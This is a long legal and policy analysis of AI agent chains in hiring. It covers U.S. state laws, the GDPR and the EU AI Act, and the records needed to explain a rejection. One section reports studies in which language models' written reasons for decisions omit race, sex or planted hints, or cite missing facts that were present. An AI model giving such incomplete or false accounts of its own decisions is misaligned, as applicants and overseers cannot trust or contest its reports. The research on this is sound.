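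The privilege does not cover raw applicant data, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data. Workday did not control that data because its contracts gave it no right to obtain it on demand. Some customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday instead. In a chain with several vendors, each company could refer plaintiffs to another in the same way. The plaintiffs did win Workday's reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff.

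The ruling makes it safer for a company to look for bias, but mainly if it keeps the results to itself. Vendor B would weaken its claim to privilege if it sent its test results to the employer, who needs them most, or to Vendor C. Local Law 144, however, requires employers to publish an audit, which makes the audit hard to present as confidential legal advice. Companies can run a private test before commissioning the public audit. DLA Piper already suggests that employers have lawyers conduct a privileged review of their existing audits.

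A private test can help applicants if the company fixes the problems it finds, but the company can also use the results to choose which data to give the public auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe this danger as "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the best-looking figures.

### Credit for testing by choice

California and Connecticut encourage testing by letting it count as evidence. Since October 2025, California's regulations have let agencies consider anti-bias testing, or its absence, when they investigate or decide a discrimination complaint about automated hiring, according to Epstein Becker Green. Connecticut's law, signed in May 2026 and taking full effect in October 2027, lets courts consider anti-bias testing and similar efforts to avoid discrimination. It also bars employers from arguing in their defense that software made the decision.

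Neither state promises that a company that tested will win. A company that wants credit for a test also normally has to show what it did and found, which is hard to do while claiming the privilege Workday obtained. A company with poor results may therefore prefer to keep them secret in both states. This is riskier in California, because a company that shows no tests may look like one that ran none. It is unclear whether a California agency could count the lack of disclosed tests against a company that tested but claimed privilege.

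An employer that uses a chain of agents would also want credit for its vendors' tests, but a careful agency would give more weight to one test of the whole chain. The employer is usually best placed to run that test, because it received the applications and saw the final list. New York's law requires audits but gives the employer no particular reason to test the whole chain.

### The dispute over New York's law

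Critics object most to employers' power to decide whether the law covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* makes this point, and *Null Compliance* adds that two employers using identical software could have different duties if they describe their hiring processes differently. Gerchick and colleagues argue that the audits are also inadequate tests of bias because they leave out some people, combine data in unclear ways and examine one tool at a time when applicants face several tools and human reviewers.

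The good results in published audits may come from a sample made up mostly of employers that had good results to publish. In 13 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues cite, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the penalty for violations, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 for a full year.

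Even *Null Compliance* credits the law with creating a market for auditors and making some information about these tools public. Before the law, applicants could rarely see any employer's selection rates. These gains matter more as federal agencies withdraw from disparate impact cases, because the law still requires someone to calculate the rates. Critics also accept that a missing audit proves nothing if the employer never used a tool the law covers.

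The department has told the Comptroller that it sees no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relies mostly on complaints because its resources are limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Without these steps, the department is unlikely to detect widespread non-compliance even if it exists.

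## Which newer laws require notice and an explanation, and from whom?

Some newer state laws on automated decisions require an explanation of why an employer rejected an applicant. The two most detailed, in Colorado and California, apply from 1 January 2027. Applicants don't get this explanation from New York City's audits, which give figures for groups, or from the federal notice after a rejection, which names a company to contact.

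| Law | Applies from | What an applicant gets | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | A general notice beforehand; a written account within 30 days of a rejection; correction of facts and a human review on request | The employer, using documents its vendors must supply |
| California, privacy regulations on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | A detailed notice beforehand; the output and how the software reached it, on request; an opt-out or appeal, except for some hiring tools | The employer, if it is large enough |
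| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI, in a clause that speaks of "an employee"; a ban on discriminatory effects | The employer |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 2027 for notices to applicants | Notice that the employer uses such software | The employer |
| Texas, HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | No notice from private employers; a ban on intentional discrimination | Anyone who develops or deploys the AI system |

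An employer violates the Illinois Human Rights Act if it uses AI in recruitment or hiring with a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, or if it fails to tell "an employee" that it uses AI for such purposes. The notice requirement may not cover job applicants because they aren't yet employees, a difficulty older applicants also face under the federal age statute. Applicants can argue that a notice about recruitment makes little sense if it goes only to people who already have the job. The statute doesn't say when the notice is due or what it must contain. The state's Department of Human Rights drafted rules on both points but withdrew them in June 2026. The notice clause names only the employer, so vendors it hires don't share the duty.

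Connecticut's first obligations took effect on 1 October 2026 and concern layoffs. Employers that officially warn of a mass layoff must disclose whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Notices to applicants become mandatory a year later. In a delegation chain, the notice may matter less than the same law's ban on blaming the software for a decision.

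Texas forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the statute, a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent, so an impact ratio of 0.66 for the whole chain would not be enough to prove it. The act would cover Judge Lin's hypothetical vendor that knowingly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, because it applies to vendors directly. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

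### What Colorado requires

Colorado passed a broader act in 2024 that would have required companies using AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The governor approved its replacement in May 2026. The new law focuses mainly on notice, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The employer's duties begin when the output "materially influences" an employment decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This threshold is much lower than New York City's, where a score that counts for a third of a total may fall outside the audit law. In rules it drafted in August, the Colorado Department of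 Law gives an example of a covered rejection in which the score counts equally with those of human interviewers.

The act excludes routine scheduling, so it doesn't cover an agent that only books interviews. It also excludes "search", and the vendor of a sourcing agent might try to rely on that exclusion. But the act lists "search" with advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, which suggests that legislators were thinking of consumer websites. An agent that finds and ranks candidates is doing something closer to selection.

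An employer covered by the act owes applicants something at three points:

- Before it uses the software, it must give a clear notice that it does so and explain how to get more information. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
- Within 30 days of a rejection, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how to ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data used.
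- If the applicant asks, it must tell her how to obtain and correct her data, and offer a human review of the decision as far as that is commercially reasonable.

She can correct facts, but the act doesn't require anyone to correct opinions, predictions or scores.

### When does a score count?

The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, but they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters (Staney, 2026), quotes the main provision. If the employer reviews the software's score, ranking or recommendation about a person before or during the decision, the rules presume that this output materially influenced the outcome.

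The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has decided against the software's output also helps. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but records of the review would probably defeat it. An employer whose manager simply hires the first name on the list cannot rebut the presumption.

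This is nearly the same question that Chang's test raises about vendors, which is how often recruiters depart from the software's recommendations. Someone suing a vendor has to find evidence of this, whereas in Colorado the employer has to produce it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed an October version of the presumption, which applied when the employer had reviewed the output and the output agreed with the decision. The Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree. That is true, but the presumption determines only whether the notice duties apply, not whether anyone discriminated. If the presumption is wrong, the employer usually just has to send an explanation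 that the act didn't require.

The presumption isn't needed for most applicants in the invented case. The recruiter never saw those below Vendor C's cutoff, so no one reviewed their scores and the employer can't cite human review. The act itself covers outputs that affect a decision by "constraining, ranking, scoring" and similar means.

Colorado's act less clearly covers Vendor A's filter if the filter only applies the hiring manager's criteria. Crenshaw wanted the rules to state that such tools are outside the act. The October draft only accepted a consistently applied hard cut-off as one way to rebut the presumption. So Colorado might still cover a filter that *Mobley* and New York City's law would probably both leave out, and the employer would have to show why the filter's output shouldn't count.

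### Which vendor is a developer, and which is a deployer?

Colorado's law calls the employer a "deployer" and the company that supplies the software a "developer". A developer must give each deployer a statement of the tool's intended and inappropriate uses, its known limitations, the categories of training data as far as the developer knows them, and instructions for use and for human review. It must also supply whatever the employer reasonably needs to write its notices. It can withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the employer when it does.

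A vendor has these duties only if it marketed, configured, contracted or licensed its product for this kind of decision. Vendor B therefore owes the documents if its Agent Card offers candidate scoring. If the employer's coordinating agent instead used a general people-search agent, the employer may have no right to any documents but would still have to write to the applicants.

The act is clearer than *Mobley* about the company that supplies the language model in B's scoring agent. The supplier of a component is a developer only if it designed, marketed or configured the component for such tools, and it is exempt if a vendor built the component in without the supplier's actual knowledge. A general chatbot isn't covered if its maker doesn't market it for decisions like hiring and its usage policy forbids that use.

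When one vendor's product contains another's, the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the outer vendor, which it calls a "midstream developer", to collect the inner vendor's documents and pass them on. Vendor A would fit that description if it agreed to do all the screening and bought its scores from B. In the invented case, none of the vendors' products contains another, so only the employer is in a position to collect all three sets of documents. If the employer rents its coordinating agent from another company, that company looks like the midstream developer.

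Vendor C is harder to classify. The August draft defined "deploy" as making use of covered technology in a way that materially influences a decision, and C uses B's scores this way. Read literally, the definition would make C a deployer that owes applicants its own notice and explanation. The department probably didn't intend this, since it wrote the rules to separate the parties' roles, but the wording isn't limited to employers. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reported that when the department opened the rules to comment, it asked the public about responsibilities when employers rely on AI operated by outside vendors.

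If an applicant sues for discrimination under Colorado law, the act requires the court to divide fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share in the violation. A developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised and the tool materially influenced the decision. Vendor C would again argue that its share was small.

An applicant can't sue over a missing notice or explanation. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties, and until 2030 must first give most offenders 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for this work in the first year, enough to fund two-fifths of one position.

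### What California requires

California's rules are regulations under its Consumer Privacy Act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for an association of privacy professionals, compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to a business that has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado sets no minimum size and also covers non-profits.

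California also covers fewer uses of the software. The software must replace human decision-making, meaning the business makes the decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they have the authority to change the decision, know how to interpret the output, and analyse it together with other relevant information.

If the recruiter in the invented case reads the profile of the person ranked 20th, considers it properly and turns her down, California's rules would not apply. Colorado's probably would, unless the employer could document the recruiter's review. The person ranked 84th, whose profile nobody opened, has rights in both states.

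Where California's rules do apply, they require more disclosure before the decision. By the time it collects the data, the employer has to describe the kinds of personal information that affect the output, the type of output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what role a human plays. It also has to explain the applicant's right to opt out and how it would decide if she did.

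Afterwards the applicant can ask what the software was for, how it processed her information, what it output, what the result was and how the employer used the output. The business must also let her opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

Under an important exception for hiring, the employer needn't offer either option if it uses the software solely to assess a person's ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The exception would be hard to apply to many match scores because they measure more than ability. LinkedIn's agent counts a candidate's readiness to answer messages, and Eightfold's score reportedly includes how likely someone is to join a company like the employer. An employer that wants to rely on the exception has to find out what goes into each vendor's score, and would do better with a vendor that scores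 qualifications separately from willingness.

### One applicant under both laws

A Sacramento resident applies in January 2027 for a job in Denver with the hypothetical employer, which also does business in California and is large enough for that state's rules to apply. Colorado's act protects her because it covers anyone whose opportunity in Colorado is being evaluated, wherever they live. California's rules protect her as a resident. Vendor A's filter lets her through, Vendor B scores her 2.5 out of 5, Vendor C ranks her well below the cutoff for its list, and the recruiter never opens her profile.

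The employer can satisfy Colorado's first duty with a link on its careers page that names no vendor. California's notice is harder to provide because it has to describe the output and the information used to produce it by the time the candidate applies. As with New York City's notice, the employer would have to restrict its coordinating agent to vendors whose data and outputs the notice already describes.

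She then hears nothing, because the software left her off the list. In Colorado, the employer would break the law by not writing to her within 30 days of the decision, which for her was probably the moment C's line took effect. It has to write even if it never sends ordinary rejection emails. Up to 917 people may be entitled to the same letter. Under the August draft, an employer that has both an email address and a postal address for someone would have to use both.

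The employer writes the letter, and none of the vendors has to sign it. The statute requires only a description of the decision and of the software's role. The August draft added the principal reasons, which an applicant would most want to know, and didn't accept a vague reference to the employer's internal standards. The letter would have to identify any inference used as a reason, along with the personal data behind it, and give any score used as a reason.

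Her letter would therefore explain that one company's software scored her 2.5 out of 5 against the job's criteria and that another's left her off the shortlist because of that score. The reasons might be that B found little evidence of managing staff and predicted low interest in the job from a public profile she hadn't updated. The letter would add that no person reviewed her application, and how to exercise her rights. To write it, and to answer her if she asks California's questions too, the employer needs something from every vendor:

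| From | For Colorado's letter and follow-up | For California's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | The tool's name and version; the criteria it set, including any it inferred | How it compared her details with the criteria |
| Vendor B | Her score; the main reasons; any inferences; the sources of the outside data | The parameters that produced 2.5 |
| Vendor C | Where the line fell, and whether anything except B's score decided it | Her place in the ranking and how it settled the result |

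If B scored her against criteria that Vendor A had inferred from the recruiter's past hires, one of the main reasons for her score of 2.5 came from A, even though she passed A's filter.

B may refuse to disclose its reasons, claiming they are a trade secret. The act excuses the employer from giving details of the software and its data that the developer hasn't supplied, but the employer must still describe the software's role. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an employer that couldn't give the principal reasons would not have complied with the August draft. The law firm concluded that a tool whose vendor can't explain individual results would be unusable for jobs in Colorado. Employers therefore have a reason to reject such vendors before anyone applies, but a coordinating agent that picks vendors by price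 or speed won't do so unless someone instructs it to.

If the applicant asks for more information, the adopted rules give the employer 15 days to respond. The October draft would have required the employer to name its data sources, including specific data brokers and social media companies, and would have presumed that it knew the sources its vendors used. The employer would also have had 15 days to list any other companies that held the relevant data. Crenshaw objects that an employer with many applicants and vendors may be unable to trace every source, and that employers can comply with the act by naming only categories of sources. This objection is reasonable for the brokers that supply B's suppliers but weak for B, because the employer's software sent B the application.

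Suppose the answer shows that the outdated profile belongs to another woman with the same name. She can have the fact corrected but has no right to a corrected score, so the useful step is the human review. The employer must confirm her request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without using AI. The reviewer must consider the original evidence and understand the main factors behind the score, and may not simply defer to it. If a tenth of the 917 asked for a review, the employer's one recruiter would have to read about 92 applications without AI, more than the 83 on the shortlist. Employers will argue that human review is not "commercially reasonable", and that argument gets stronger once someone else has taken the job.

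Her right to appeal in California would not depend on that phrase. But she would have no such right if B's score had covered only her ability to do the work and the employer could show that the software worked without discriminating.

### What could still stop the state laws

Colorado's attorney general can't yet enforce the act. In April 2026 xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued over the 2024 version, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. Staney reports that the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The duties still begin on 1 January, so an employer that ignores them is relying on the outcome of the suit. The legislature has since removed the 2024 version's central duty, to prevent discrimination, and challenging a requirement to send explanations may call for different arguments.

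Congress could override all five laws at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate struck it out in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a bill to replace them with a national standard. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name.

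The bill was to spare some state laws, including those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI, but employment was not on the list. But the order can't displace a state statute by itself, and in late November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still described the Colorado and California rules as taking effect on 1 January.

Some employment law might survive even if Congress overrode state AI laws. The House's version exempted laws that treat AI the same as other methods. Under that exemption, an applicant could still bring an ordinary state discrimination claim over a vendor's filter, including one under California's *Raines* decision. She would probably lose Colorado's letter and Illinois's notice, because those requirements apply only to automated systems. The override would remove the explanation that might show her she had a discrimination claim.

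### Europe lets the applicant ask the scorer

Under the American laws, the employer writes the explanation and has to get the information for it from its vendors. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, can give an applicant a claim against the vendor that scored her. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

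The leading case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), is about credit. A German bank refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained the general method but kept the weights secret. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

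The Court worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Someone rejected by a delegation chain would face a similar gap.

Under *SCHUFA*, B's score of 2.5 would be a decision if C's shortlist depends heavily on it. C's shortlist would also be a decision, because the recruiter interviews only the people on it. Neither would count if the recruiter really read every application and often disagreed with the scores. The Court hasn't yet applied the ruling to a recruitment vendor, but the ruling's wording fits an employment contract at least as well as a loan.

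It is harder to say whose decision it is. These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process the data. SCHUFA was a controller in its own right. A hiring vendor will usually say it is only a "processor" that follows the employer's instructions, and if that is true, the employer has to answer for the score. B would struggle to defend that claim if it chose the outside data itself or kept applicants' details to improve its product. The same facts would make B's score more likely to count as a consumer report in the United States.

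If B is a controller, it generally needs the applicant's explicit consent, a specific law or contractual necessity to make such a decision. Unless a law provides other safeguards, she can demand human intervention and contest the result. She can also demand an explanation directly from B. She can sue for compensation if a breach of the regulation has caused her damage, which she can't do under Colorado's act. If B obtained data about her from other sources, it would normally also have to tell her within a month, which is important if she has never heard of B.

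*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, settles much of what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, in a form she could understand. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every step would not be.

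B could explain to the applicant in the example that two more years of managing staff would have raised her score from 2.5 to 3.5. That is more useful to her than a list of features, but she may still not know whether 3.5 would have put her on the shortlist, which only C can tell her.

The Court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would expose its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. In Colorado, the developer itself decides whether to withhold information and notifies the employer if it does, though the attorney general could challenge the decision.

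### The AI Act's duties along the supply chain

The EU's AI Act imposes duties whether or not a human took part in the decision. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The "provider", usually the vendor, must manage risks, check the quality of its data, write instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and assess it against the act's requirements before selling it. The "deployer", usually the employer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell applicants that the system is being used. Anyone significantly affected by the resulting decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision.

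Each of the three vendors in the invented case would be the provider of its own system. The act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply components or services used in it, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs. So if Vendor A built Vendor B's scoring into its product, they would have to agree in advance on what B discloses. Two agents that connect through an Agent Card and exchange one batch of scores would hardly meet this requirement.

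An employer can also become a provider by accident. Under the act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. If a coordinating agent picked a general people-search agent and used it to rank applicants, the employer could take on all of a vendor's duties, including the assessment before use. The search agent's maker would normally have to help with documents and access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change of use.

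The AI Act's duties for hiring systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants in Europe have to rely mainly on the GDPR, and employers can't count on receiving the documentation that the Act will require their vendors to provide.

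## What records would let someone explain a rejection?

An employer can write the letter that Colorado requires, or answer a European applicant's questions, only if someone recorded what happened to the application. The record needs to include which agent removed the applicant, what data it used, which criterion she failed, which version of the software was running, who gave the instruction, and whether a person looked at the result.

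### One applicant's trail

In the invented case, Vendor A let the Sacramento applicant through, Vendor B scored her 2.5 out of 5, and Vendor C left her off the shortlist. To explain this, each vendor's agent would have to record something like the following, under a reference number that all three share:

| What to record | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Passed the filter | 2.5 out of 5 | Ranked 412th of 740, not forwarded |
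| Data | Her application | Her application and a public profile, with a saved copy | B's scores and reasons, in the order C's agent read them |
| Criterion | Six requirements, four from the posting and two inferred from the recruiter's past hires | Closeness to A's six requirements, and predicted interest in the job | The 83 highest scores |
| Version | Model, prompt and settings on that date | The same | The same |
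| Instruction | Task from the employer's coordinating agent | The same | The same |
| Human review | None | None | None |

The coordinating agent would also have to record why it picked each vendor and what each vendor's Agent Card listed that day. The employer's own system would have to record which profiles the recruiter opened.

Explaining the result requires all three entries. C removed her because B gave her a low score, partly because of the other woman's profile and partly because she failed the two requirements that A had inferred.

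The model version matters because a score means little without it. *Can AI Judge You?* compared four models' scores out of 100 with their yes-or-no recommendations. The score that best separated a yes from a no was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a 60 was a good result from the first and a poor one from the second. If B replaced its model and C kept the same cut-off, different people would reach the recruiter. The order of the résumés also matters. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when they saw it second, and two of them usually picked the weaker one when it came second.

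The paper recommends recording the evidence, the assessment of it, any authorised exception and the decision separately. If a manager waives a licence requirement for one candidate, the candidate advances as if she had the licence, and an entry that reads only "passed" would not show the waiver. The researchers did not test whether such records help a reviewer catch mistakes.

### What the agents don't pass on

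The data an employer's own software receives isn't enough to build this trail. Google's protocol lets agents cooperate without showing each other how they work, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* describes them as potentially opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the client gets an Agent Card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's model or plan. As the client, the coordinating agent can therefore log which agent it used, when, and what came back, but not the outside data that agent used or the version of its model.

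The protocol does allow B to send more, however. A result can contain structured data as well as text, so an employer could request the record with the score and refuse any score that arrives without the record. A coordinating agent that picks vendors minutes after the applications arrive would need that condition in its standard request, because nobody would be there to negotiate it.

When an agent chooses vendors at run time, the employer also needs a way to prove later who they were. Agent Cards can now carry a digital signature, which Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists among the project's achievements of the year. A signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. But signing is optional, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, and a vendor can later publish a different card, so the employer still has to save the one its agent read.

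Even if every company keeps good logs, it may not be possible to combine them. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that when an agent at one organisation delegates to an agent at a second, which delegates to one at a third, no standard ensures that the three logs are consistent or even in compatible formats. A shared reference number in all three logs would be a modest start.

According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argued in 2023 that once companies build AI systems out of many parts, responsibility falls on many actors instead of one organisation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user at the end of such a chain may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep what it knows to itself, probably to protect commercial secrets, it may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the way the parts interact. The third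 reason applies in the Sacramento applicant's case, because A's inferred requirements removed nobody until B scored people against them.

### Is the written reason the real one?

B's one-sentence reason is the entry most people would read first, and it may be the least reliable. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) also checked whether the models in their résumé tests disclosed the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11% higher for Black and female candidates. The decision flipped with the signal of race or sex on 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning mentioned neither race nor sex on any of them. Some of the 63 may have flipped by chance, leaving nothing to mention, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall gap, and the reasoning didn't account for that either.

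Other experiments measure how often a model mentions a known influence on its answer. Researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user prefers one answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve downloadable reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. If that carries over to hiring, a vendor that saves only the final answer discards the text more likely to mention what influenced the decision. The final answer is also what the next agent in a chain usually receives. The figures depend on the method used to classify the text, and three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

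Telling a model to ignore an influence may make its explanations worse. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, ran the hint test on two small models. The models named the hint 22.5% and 12.0% of the time, after adjustment for answers that changed by chance. When also told to disregard the user's opinion, they named it 1.9% and 0% of the time. Employers commonly instruct screening software to disregard sex and race. If hiring works the same way, such an instruction could remove sex from the explanation even when it still affected the decision.

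The same paper reprints a hiring example from earlier research. GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it picked the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never sex.

Those reasons were incomplete, but a reason can also be false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied small models choosing among encyclopedia entries, not job applicants, to answer quiz questions. When a model rejected an entry for lacking a specific fact, the entry contained that fact about 32% of the time. Rastogi also inserted the supposedly missing fact and asked again. In two of three designs, this moved the choice towards the rejected entry no more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length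 did. Asking a model to check requirements one by one doesn't solve this. In *Can AI Judge You?*, models' checklists caught the removal of required qualifications from résumés between 26% and 87% of the time, depending on the model.

If B's reason is "no evidence of managing staff", anyone with the résumé can check whether that is true, but it is harder to tell whether it mattered. Even if she has managed nobody, the 2.5 may have come mostly from the other woman's profile. The log should therefore label the reason as text the model wrote, and someone has to test separately whether it was the cause.

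### Running the decision again

One such test is counterfactual re-running, in which someone changes one input, keeps the rest the same and sees whether the result changes. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies it to single decisions:

shift = the applicant's actual score − the score after replacing protected traits, and features that stand in for them, with those of the favoured group

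If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the method flags the decision. It needs only two runs per applicant and no access to the scorer's workings, so B could allow the test without revealing its trade secrets.

Barach tested the method on census and criminal-risk records, not hiring records. Reviewing the 5% of decisions it ranked highest uncovered 55% of the people it counted as harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers went by group membership. But the method counts people as harmed if their result flips in this same test, so these figures measure how efficiently it sorts cases, not whether it finds everything a court would call discrimination. The method also misses any stand-in that nobody listed.

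Luo and colleagues instead delete from the input everything the model's explanation did not credit, then ask the model again. If B's explanation mentions only skills and experience, the second run would leave out the candidate's name, address and graduation date. A different score would mean either that one of the deleted details had mattered or that the model's answers vary even when the input is the same.

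A new score from B doesn't show whether she would have been interviewed, because C still has to rank it. Suppose B scores her 3.5 without the wrong profile, but the lowest score on C's list was 4. Correcting the profile alone would not have got her an interview. Dropping A's two inferred requirements might also raise her score only to 3.5, while making both changes would raise it to 4.5. Neither error would then be the sole cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases by re-running individual steps of an agent's work and using a method from game theory to divide the credit among steps that interact.

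Because a language model's answers vary between runs, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compares every changed re-run with a control in which the agent repeats its original action. Canale and Soulis worked with simulated back-office tasks for an online shop, which they could restore exactly to any earlier point. Even so, only 103 of 143 recorded runs ended the same way in at least four of five restarts.

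For the Sacramento applicant, someone might run the whole chain 20 times unchanged and 20 times without the wrong profile. If she made the shortlist in 2 of the unchanged runs and 15 of the others, the profile mattered. If the counts were 9 and 11, it would be hard to blame the profile, and the honest explanation would be that her rejection was partly luck, though a vendor is unlikely to admit that in its written reason.

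A re-run like this needs more than a log of results. B must have saved the public profile as it was that day, because the page may have changed. The vendors must still be able to run the old versions of their models. The re-run also needs the scores of all 740 applicants, because C ranks them against each other.

### Signed records of who asked whom

Re-running may show that B's score was the problem, but not which company is responsible for B's agent or whether anyone authorised it to act. Several proposals use digital signatures to establish these facts. These are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check.

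*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a system in which the recruiter would create a digital authorisation for the coordinating agent, much as people let a calendar app read their appointments. A vendor could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the requested action. The authorisation doesn't cover what the vendor does next. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes related proposals to give each running AI system an identifier that links it to an accountable party. That would help an applicant work out whom to ask or sue, but it wouldn't show that the system did its job well.

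*Provable Authority* also proposes checking an agent's permissions against the same dated record that governs a company's human staff. Someone could then look up whether the coordinating agent had authority to hire a scoring vendor on the day it did so. This would be useful evidence of whether B was the employer's legal agent or subagent.

The difficulty grows with each hand-off. *AI Identity* reports that existing login standards handle a single delegation well, but that no protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to do what at the third or fourth. *AIP* (2026) would fix this with a token that travels with the task and gains a signed entry from each agent. *HDP* (2026) ties the whole chain to the original human authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that such a chain is both a permission and a record, but every company has to sign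 its part, and nobody can always enforce that across a mixed group of systems. *HDP* cites a 2025 survey in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent in a long chain either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. Stopping would leave a record that a person had approved the next vendor, though a recruiter who gets many such requests may start to approve them without reading them.

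Each agent's output also needs a signature. In Liu and Yu (2026), *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the software that runs the agent computes and signs a hash of every output. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The language model never holds the signing key. Both companies also sign each hand-off. If only B signed, someone who stole B's key could invent a hand-off from the employer. With both signatures required, the employer's missing signature would expose the fake. This protection fails if someone has both keys.

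The signatures add little delay. In a small test over Google's protocol, with one agent finding another through its Agent Card, a task took 813.1 milliseconds on average with the signatures and 770.8 without. The signatures would prove that B returned exactly 2.5 and that the employer's agent had asked for the score, but they would be equally valid if the score were based on the wrong woman's profile.

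### How long to keep the records, and at what cost to privacy

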